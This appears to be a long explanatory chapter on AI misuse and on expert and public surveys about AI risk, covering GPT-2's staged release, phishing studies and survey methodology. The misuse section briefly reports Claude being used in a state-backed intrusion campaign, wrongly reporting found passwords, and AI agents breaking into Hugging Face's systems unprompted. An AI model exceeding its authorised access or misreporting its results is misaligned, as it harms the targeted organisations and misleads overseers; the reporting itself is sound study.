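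Brundage, Avin and colleagues wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to consider misuse when choosing what to work on. They also proposed borrowing practices from computer security, such as paying experts to attack a system before release. Their most disputed suggestion was that AI researchers reconsider their habit of publishing everything. In areas of special concern, a laboratory could assess the risks before publication, share some results only with trusted groups, or let people use a system over the internet without releasing the model. They presented these measures as options to study and recognised that secrecy has drawbacks, since open publication helps defenders and lets others check the work.

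### The staged release of GPT-2

A year later, OpenAI tried the suggestion. When it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the larger ones and the training data. Its stated reasons were possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts, and spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, but thought that AI researchers would eventually need rules on publication.

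| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million weights |
| 20 August | 774 million weights |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion weights, the full model |

Many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Some accused the company of seeking publicity, and headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release" made the accusation easy to believe. Academics complained that they could not check claims about a model they could not examine, while any large company could build its own. In an essay for The Gradient, Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, arguing that wide access to image editing had taught the public not to trust every photograph.

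Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) offered evidence for releasing models openly in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover, a model similar in size to GPT-2 that wrote fake news articles. Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, distinguishing them from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative they tested. Withholding a model might therefore deprive defenders of their best tool. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released a copy of the full-size GPT-2. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000, so by then the delay could stop only people with less money or skill than they had.

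In its report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 of the version released in August. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that they could adapt the model to produce propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on alone.

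That last finding fits both the view that GPT-2 was never dangerous and the view that caution worked. The report came out with the full model, so its evidence concerned the smaller versions and other people's copies. OpenAI also had few ways to detect a propagandist who used the text quietly. With GPT-3 the following year, OpenAI kept the model's weights private and let customers use it over the internet, where the company could watch for abuse and cut people off. The 2018 report had included this option, which also suited OpenAI because it wanted to charge for access.

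### Misuse up to 2026

The prediction about tailored messages has held up best. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Generic messages got 12% of recipients to click on a link, while messages written by human experts and messages that AI researched and wrote without help each got 54%. With AI, attackers mostly no longer had to choose between sending a few good messages and sending many bad ones.

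The evidence from 2025 was less clear on whether AI had made attackers more capable or only faster. In October, OpenAI reported that criminals and state groups were adding its models to old methods and not gaining new abilities from them. A month later, Anthropic, another AI laboratory, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes wrongly reported finding working passwords. Outside security experts complained that the company had published too little technical detail for them to check its account. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can get into a real company's systems. Nobody had directed the agents to attack that company, so it was not misuse, but an attacker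 could use the same skills.

Evidence for the predicted use of AI in political deception has been weaker. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined 78 examples of AI-generated content from that year's elections and found that half had no deceptive purpose. For the deceptive ones, they judged that people could have made similar material cheaply without AI.

The 2018 scenarios hardly featured one of the worst harms, the use of AI to generate videos of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in January 2026 that it had found 3,440 such videos during 2025, compared with 13 the year before. More reports and better searching can explain part of this more than 250-fold rise, but not all of it.

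In a trial published in February 2026, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind involved in making a virus. Half could use language models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and half could use only the internet. About 5% of those with language models and 7% of those without completed the core sequence, a difference well within chance. The result surprised people who had feared that the models would help a great deal. However, the group with language models did somewhat better on most individual steps, such as growing cells, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models were also about a year old by the summer of 2026.

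## What AI researchers said in surveys

Frey and Osborne relied on a small group of specialists to judge which jobs computers could do. Others sent questionnaires to hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, asking when machines would match people at most kinds of work and whether that would turn out well. Bostrom cited one such survey in *Superintelligence*, and one of his critics responded with his own poll. The published numbers differ widely, often for reasons that have little to do with what the researchers believed.

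### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, because existing terms such as "artificial general intelligence" would have associated the survey with one camp. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Then, assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, they assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

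| Group | Replies | Even chance of HLMI by (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
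| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The overall 18% figure for catastrophe depends heavily on who took part. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted in Oxford, supplied 42% of the replies and gave the highest estimate. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7%.

Such conferences attract people who think general AI is achievable, but other audiences were much more doubtful. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of the 123 people who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4% answered "never" when asked by what year there would be an even chance of general AI.

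Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". They then urged 28 non-respondents by email to answer, and three did, too few to show whether the rest thought differently from those who had taken part. They wrote that their aim was to gauge perceptions and that nobody should treat the results as well-founded predictions.

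### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, who thought that fear of superintelligence confused intelligence with autonomy, wanted to know what more established researchers expected. AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts about AI, describes his poll in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016, AAAI, the field's main American scientific society, sent the poll to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for a long record of important work. The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

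Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". In September, Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted both the 67.5% and the 25% as agreeing with him.

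Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken the poll and answered "more than 25 years", and he was surprised that his answer was used as evidence that he was not worried. Bostrom, too, had written that the dates in his own survey were probably too early. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. On their reading, the two surveys agreed about dates, and only Bostrom's had asked about harm. More than half of the most-cited authors who answered Bostrom's survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher.

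Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted his apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that people should assess claims about AI risk with data and that his poll had supplied some. He wrote that "time will tell" on the details of the arguments.

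Dafoe and Russell were right on their main point, that a poll about dates cannot show whether experts see a threat. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 40 years may dread it, while one who expects it in 15 may look forward to it. But their evidence was weaker than they made it sound. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors had replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. The 15% threshold also covered outcomes that were merely bad on balance, and the group's average for existential catastrophe alone was 8%.

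Etzioni's sample of senior researchers was larger than Bostrom's and included Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks. A quarter of his respondents thought superintelligence would never come, which is a real disagreement with Bostrom. Dafoe and Russell mentioned this result only by inverting it, joking that the headline could have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

### Larger surveys from 2016 to 2019

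By the time of this exchange, another team had asked a larger group of researchers about both dates and outcomes. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these 1,634 researchers, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The team, which included Dafoe, defined HLMI much more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

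The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years (by 2061) and a 10% chance within nine years. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that the long-run result would be extremely good and a 5% chance that it would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Respondents thought a very fast intelligence explosion was possible but unlikely, giving a median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI.

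The questionnaire also included an extract from Russell's argument about badly specified objectives. About 70% of respondents said this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Many researchers thus shared Russell's concern but agreed with Andrew Ng that it was not yet a priority. Nearly half (48%) wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

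Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, tested whether Müller and Bostrom's dates were early because so many of their respondents worked on general AI. He went back to their definition of HLMI and put the question to 200 authors from two broad AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. He did not publish a response rate. The median date for an even chance was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the roboticists, two decades or more later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040. (Nobody actually answered "2061", because the form offered only a few dates, such as 2050 and 2075, and Walsh interpolated between them.)

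Walsh also asked his respondents about the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled by hand. Frey and Osborne's group had judged 37 of them automatable, while the median was 33 among the AI authors and 29 among the roboticists. These larger groups of specialists were somewhat more cautious than Frey and Osborne's group, but the difference was too small to overturn the 47% figure based on that group's labels.

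A team led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran a survey in late 2019 that produced two papers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) covers dates and outcomes. The team contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences as in 2016 and got 524 replies (20%), 296 of them usable for the forecasts. The companion paper reports 524 replies from 3,030 people (17%), a total that includes respondents from 2016 whom the team contacted again. The survey now defined HLMI as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2060, and the median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

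| Survey | Replies | What HLMI meant | Even chance of HLMI by | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| Walsh, 2017 | 301, rate not published | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) | Not asked |
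| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 of 2,652 | Over 90% of paid tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 | 2% (median) |

The definitions range from a fairly competent machine to one that outperforms everyone at everything, yet the last three surveys produced nearly the same date. Respondents may have answered with a general idea of "human-level AI" in mind rather than the exact definition. Müller and Bostrom's respondents and Walsh's were given the same definition, but their estimates differed by more than 20 years, which suggests that the choice of respondents mattered more than the definition.

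The companion paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), is the better guide to what worried researchers about existing systems. Each respondent rated five of 13 problems by how important it was for companies and governments to manage them over the next ten years. Respondents gave the highest ratings to bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. They rated unemployment and bias in hiring slightly lower. These concerns closely match cases that had been in the news, such as COMPAS and the Uber crash.

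Of the researchers surveyed, 58% strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. Nearly a third (31%) said they would resign or threaten to if their own employer took up work on autonomous weapons. Researchers in the United States rated their trust in the US military at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, while scientific associations scored above 2. A few months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of research before publishing it. But only 22% thought researchers must always share a trained model, so OpenAI's decision to withhold one was less at odds with opinion in the field than the complaints suggested.

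### Means, medians and wording

Müller and Bostrom's 18% and the 5% from 2016 look like evidence that worry had fallen sharply, but the first is a mean and the second a median. Suppose five researchers put the chance of disaster at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 74%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is

$$\frac{0+1+5+10+74}{5} = 18$$

so the same five people can produce either headline. One very worried respondent raises the mean a great deal and leaves the median where it was. Real answers are lopsided in the same way. When the 2016 team's successors repeated the question in 2022, the median was 5% and the mean 14%.

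Each respondent's five probabilities had to add up to 100%, but the five medians from 2016 add up to only 80%. The middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person, so the medians together don't describe one typical researcher's opinion.

The wording of the question about dates had an even larger effect. Some 2016 respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the combined forecast was 122 years for full automation and 45 years for HLMI.

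*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024 preprint) found a similar gap in later surveys and suggested several explanations. Respondents asked about occupations had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Working through hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought of jobs as involving physical work, or pictured employers replacing staff, although they were told to consider only what was feasible. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

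The team also varied the form of the questions. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), and half were given years and asked for probabilities ("what is the chance within 40 years?"). The two forms should give matching answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 40 years away, but that people asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The inconsistency was much larger when both kinds of wording were combined. The median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. Nobody knows which form produces better forecasts, so the team averaged them.

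The averaging itself involved choices. For each respondent $i$, the analysts fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$, the chance that HLMI exists by year $t$, to the three points the person had given. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%. Two numbers describe the shape of each fitted curve, and Zhang and colleagues later reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median of each number instead. This moved the date for HLMI only from 2061 to 2058, but it moved the date for a program outperforming professional testers at all Atari games from early 2025 to late 2033.

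### The surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey three times with mostly the same questions. The published version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio described the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

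| Fieldwork | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation by | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also invited authors from four more publication venues, but their answers were similar to those from the original two conferences, so the change in sample does not explain the shift.

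The last column comes from a question introduced in 2022, on the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2016 question about outcomes instead told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, and gave extinction as an example of an extremely bad result. On that older question, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% to 10%. The 5% from 2016 and the 10% from 2024 are therefore answers to different questions. The mean answer to the newer question in 2024 was 18.3%, which happens to be almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's 18%, but those two figures also come from different questions.

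Even within the newer question, the median's rise from 5% to 10% exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half answer 10% or higher. Across the three versions of the question, about 47% did so in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

One of those versions asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. In 2023, however, 51% of those who got the narrower question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those who got the general one. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that people gave lower probabilities when asked the narrower question.

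Researchers gave high estimates of an extreme risk, but more of them were concerned about other dangers. In 2023, 86% of respondents considered the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of 11 possible dangers over the next 30 years. Manipulation of public opinion came next (79%). In 2024, less than half said the same of powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's worries about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research.

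Support for AI safety research grew after 2016, when just under half of respondents wanted society to give it more priority. The 2019 survey found 68%, but it had expanded the definition to include making systems robust and trustworthy, which few researchers would oppose. The 2022 survey returned to a definition similar to the 2016 one and also found 68%, so the 2019 wording cannot explain the whole rise. The figure was 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Researchers were more divided about how fast AI should progress. In 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic if it progressed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it progressed more slowly.

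### How some of the 2016 forecasts turned out

The 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks, which can be checked sooner than a forecast for 2061. They thought 20 of these tasks were more likely than not to be feasible within ten years. The dates below use the 2016 team's original method.

| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2019 | No program had done it by January 2022 |
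| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in July 2019, outside the tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Robots could fold clothes in 2025, but more slowly than people |
| Outperform professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 standard games in March 2020 |
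| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | Early 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an American school history exam in March 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student got 90 |

Zhang and colleagues found that two of the 2016 milestones had been met by January 2022, while the respondents' answers implied about four, with a plausible range of one to seven. The group was therefore slightly too optimistic in the short run, but within its own margin of error. The Putnam result, the largest miss above, was an error in the other direction and came about 25 years earlier than forecast. The 2019 respondents had already put the Putnam date 29 years earlier than the 2016 respondents did. Six tasks are too few to judge the group's accuracy,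 but they do not support the idea that AI researchers in general exaggerate what machines will soon be able to do.

### Missing answers and the limits of expertise

About four in five of the people contacted in 2016 did not reply, and response rates fell to about 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A low response rate can bias the results if people with certain opinions are more likely to reply. Of the 2016 respondents, 48% wanted more safety research. Among everyone contacted, the share could have been anywhere from about 10%, if all the nonrespondents disagreed, to about 89%, if they all agreed.

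The real error is probably much smaller. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so people's views about AI risk could not affect whether they opened it. (Müller and Bostrom's invitation told people that the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence*.) The 2016 team also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and called the differences small, although respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 and 11.1 for non-respondents. But neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so the shortage of senior people may not have distorted the dates much.

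According to Portfolio, the December 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its participants. These researchers know the most about the strongest systems, but they also have the largest financial interest in them.

Even a perfectly representative sample would not show how reliable the opinions are. AI researchers know what current methods can do, and they are well placed to judge whether Russell's problem is real. But whether advanced AI is good for humanity also depends on laws, markets, wars and what voters will tolerate, and machine learning research provides no training in these. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation at predicting political events. They hoped AI would be easier to predict because technical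 progress is often regular, but that reason applies to predicting when advances will happen, not what their social effects will be.

Many respondents seem not to have thought long about their answers. A third of those surveyed in 2016 said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected it in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74, although both groups published at the same conferences. This gap suggests that technical knowledge did not determine the forecasts. Expertise also did not give respondents a clear view of which methods would succeed. When Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and 40% chose neural networks.

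A 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite asked for forecasts from both AI experts and "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 3%. The superforecasters' record is not enough reason to prefer their figure, because they were further off than the experts on another AI question in the same tournament. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

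## What the public said in surveys

Surveys from 2015 to 2020 give little support to what commentators often assumed, that the public was hostile to AI, or that it took its ideas about AI from films and feared killer robots above all. Many respondents knew very little about AI, so a small change in a question's wording could change the results substantially.

### An American survey from June 2018

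The most detailed survey of the period comes from the United States. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 adults about support, trust, particular dangers and human-level machines. Zhang later led the 2019 survey of AI researchers and reused some of these questions, so a few of the public's answers can be compared directly with the researchers'.

The polling company YouGov recruited the respondents from its online panel. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000 who matched a sample from a large census survey on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers to correct the remaining differences, including in how people had voted in 2016. Matching can make a panel resemble the country in the respects the pollster measures, but people who join online panels may still be more comfortable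 with technology than others of the same age and education, which would make the results too favourable to AI.

Before asking for opinions, Zhang and Dafoe defined AI as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence, and showed each person five uses drawn at random from a list of 14. Of those surveyed, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% took neither side and 10% did not know. The list probably raised support somewhat, because it included uses such as translating languages, blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer, but no weapons.

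Gallup and Northeastern University got a much more favorable result in 2018, when 77% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on how people live and work over the next ten years and 23% expected a negative one. Those figures add up to 100%, so Gallup's results included no neutral or undecided respondents, whereas 38% of respondents in Zhang and Dafoe's survey were one or the other. The two polls could therefore describe the same population, even though one headline figure is nearly twice the other.

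Support for AI varied widely between groups. It was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with no education beyond high school, 59% in households earning over $100,000 and 33% in those earning under $30,000, and 47% among men and 35% among women. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people whose jobs were easier to automate had less reason to welcome AI, citing the OECD's estimates by Nedelkoska and Quintini. Their explanation is plausible for income and education but fits age poorly. The OECD found the highest risk of automation among the youngest workers, yet Americans under 38 were more supportive of AI than people in middle age.

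### Support and worry in the same people

In March 2017 the European Commission had asked similar questions for its regular Eurobarometer polls, in face-to-face interviews with nearly 30,000 people across all 28 European Union countries. Innovators Magazine reported that 68% thought robots and AI were good for society. The statement they agreed with included a reason, that these machines help people at work and at home, which made it easier to accept. But 72% also agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, and 88% that they require careful management.

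These majorities must overlap. Since 68% and 72% add up to 140%, at least 40% of respondents thought both that AI was good for society and that it took people's jobs. By the same reasoning, at least 56% thought both that it was good for society and that it needed careful management. Quoting only one of these results could make Europeans seem like either enthusiasts or opponents.

Zhang and Dafoe repeated the question about careful management in the United States, where 82% agreed, 6% disagreed and 12% did not know. In Europe, agreement ranged from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands. The Dutch and the Swedes were among the most likely to want careful management, but they also had some of the most positive views of robots and AI, so wanting careful management was not a sign of hostility. The question was also easy to agree with because it mentioned no costs and did not specify who would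 do the managing, so the 82% is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

People expressed more worry when asked about specific uses. For *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), Aaron Smith and Monica Anderson of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, described four developments to 4,135 US adults in May 2017. Pew asked about worry and enthusiasm separately, so a respondent could report both.

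| Development | Worried | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|
| Machines doing many human jobs | 72% | 33% |
| Computer programs choosing whom to hire | 67% | 22% |
| Driverless vehicles | 54% | 40% |
| Robot caregivers for older people | 47% | 44% |

Large majorities also wanted limits. For example, 85% favoured restricting machines to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for people, and 87% favoured requiring driverless vehicles to have a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. Uber's test car had a person in the driver's seat when it killed Elaine Herzberg ten months later.

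*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) tested how people in Britain reacted to eight common stories about the future. The four hopes were that AI would extend life, make it easier, provide entertainment and companionship, and give people power over their enemies. The matching fears were that people would lose their humanity, become obsolete, prefer machines to each other, or lose control to AI. Only the first two hopes produced more excitement than concern, while the other two worried people more than they excited them. Most respondents also felt unable to influence how AI developed, and many attributed this to the power of companies or governments.

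Zhang and Dafoe described AI through everyday software, whereas Cave and colleagues described possible future societies. This probably explains much of the difference in tone between the American and British results, since a person can like spam filters and still dislike the idea of a society in which nobody is needed.

### Robots and how much people knew

In Cave and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought it meant robots. Zhang and Dafoe asked roughly 500 Americans which of ten technologies used AI, without first explaining the term. All ten used AI or machine learning.

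| Technology | Share who thought it used AI |
|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% |
| Virtual assistants, such as Siri | 63% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% |
| Smart speakers | 55% |
| Drones without a human controller | 53% |
| Industrial robots | 40% |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36% |
| Google Search | 36% |
| Google Translate | 29% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% |

Most people recognized AI in technologies with a body or a voice, but not in the services they probably used most. Some respondents failed to select technologies because they were not paying attention. Even in a separate group that Zhang and Dafoe asked about "robotics", only 68% selected industrial robots. People also tend to stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes ordinary, which may be why so few selected a search engine.

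A Royal Society project in Britain produced a similar result. The polling company Ipsos MORI found that only 9% of the public had heard of machine learning, though most knew of at least one thing it could do, such as recognising speech. Rodriguez (2017) reported in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* that people were more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI used to predict crime or diagnose disease. The fear of self-driving cars may reflect the danger of being hit by a car rather than a fear of robots learned from films such as *The Terminator*.

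The Royal Society also organised dialogues, in which small groups learned about machine learning and discussed it with researchers. Participants worried that it might harm them, replace them, make services impersonal or restrict their choices. Their opinion of each use depended heavily on its purpose and who would benefit. Groups like these are too small to measure national opinion, but they give a better idea than surveys do of what people think once they understand the question.

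Zhang and Dafoe tested more directly whether the word "robot" frightened people. They asked respondents whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management, assigning each person one of the three terms at random. Agreement was 84%, 82% and 82% respectively, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. If killer robots had dominated people's thinking, mentioning robots should have raised agreement.

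In polls that listed several dangers, more people worried about jobs and privacy than about machines taking over, though that fear was also common. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association survey in which 36% thought AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity, while 60% expected it to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. The Americans in Pew's survey were more worried about hiring software than about robot caregivers. Cave and colleagues found that the story of machines taking over was the best known after those about automation.

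### Thirteen problems, ranked by the public

Each of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents considered five of 13 problems. They estimated the chance that each problem would affect large numbers of people within ten years, and rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

| Problem | Chance of affecting many Americans | Importance (0–3) |
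|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 |
| False and harmful content online | 69% | 2.53 |
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 |
| Cyberattacks | 66% | 2.59 |
| Safety of self-driving vehicles | 62% | 2.56 |
| Unemployment | 62% | 2.50 |
| AI acting against its users' values | 60% | 2.55 |
| Errors in diagnosing disease | 60% | 2.52 |
| US–China arms race | 60% | 2.52 |
| Bias in hiring | 60% | 2.54 |
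| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 2.53 |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 55% | 2.47 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 2.58 |

Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the news had widely covered the four problems respondents rated most likely. About 750 people rated each problem, so a gap of less than roughly 0.07 between importance scores could easily be chance. Data privacy scored clearly higher than critical failures, but most of the problems between them scored too closely to rank.

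Differences between people were larger. About 85% of Americans aged 73 and over rated the problems as very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. People with degrees in computer science or engineering gave lower ratings than other people.

Respondents gave the lowest importance score to the failure of critical systems, although its description mentioned accidents that could kill at least 10% of humanity. They gave a higher score to AI acting against its users' values, for which the only example was physical harm to individuals. Zhang and Dafoe attributed this to respondents discounting improbable dangers. However, respondents gave the failure of critical systems a 55% chance of affecting many Americans, only five percentage points lower than for AI acting against its users' values, and its consequences would be vastly worse. They may not have taken in the 10% figure, since half of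 them finished the whole questionnaire in 13 minutes or less.

The AI researchers whom Zhang surveyed in 2019 rated bias in criminal justice and failures of critical systems as especially important, but the public did not. Both groups agreed that privacy and surveillance were important. The two biggest disagreements concern problems that outsiders can't easily see, since few people ever have a risk score and ordinary users have little reason to think about how a power grid might fail.

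Zhang and Dafoe also asked Americans about 15 possible global risks, including AI, each serious enough to harm at least a tenth of the world's population. On average, respondents gave harmful consequences of AI a 45% chance within ten years, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest, and rated only climate change as less severe. Natural disasters had the highest chance, at 69%. The 45% is not credible as a literal forecast, because the 15 averages together imply about eight such disasters in a decade. Respondents probably chose answers near the middle of the scale. The ranking is more informative and suggests that AI was not yet a major worry for most people.

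### Whom Americans trusted

Half of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest, and 49% had as much in the US military. The figure was 44% for technology companies in general, 30% for the civilian government and 19% for Facebook. When asked separately who should be trusted to manage AI, 42% had confidence in technology companies and 27% in the federal government. About a fifth had no opinion on less familiar bodies, such as the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and campaign groups.

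Distrust of Facebook predated the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke three months before the survey. In a smaller pilot that Zhang and Dafoe ran in July 2017, Facebook already did much worse than the others. The scandal may have deepened the distrust.

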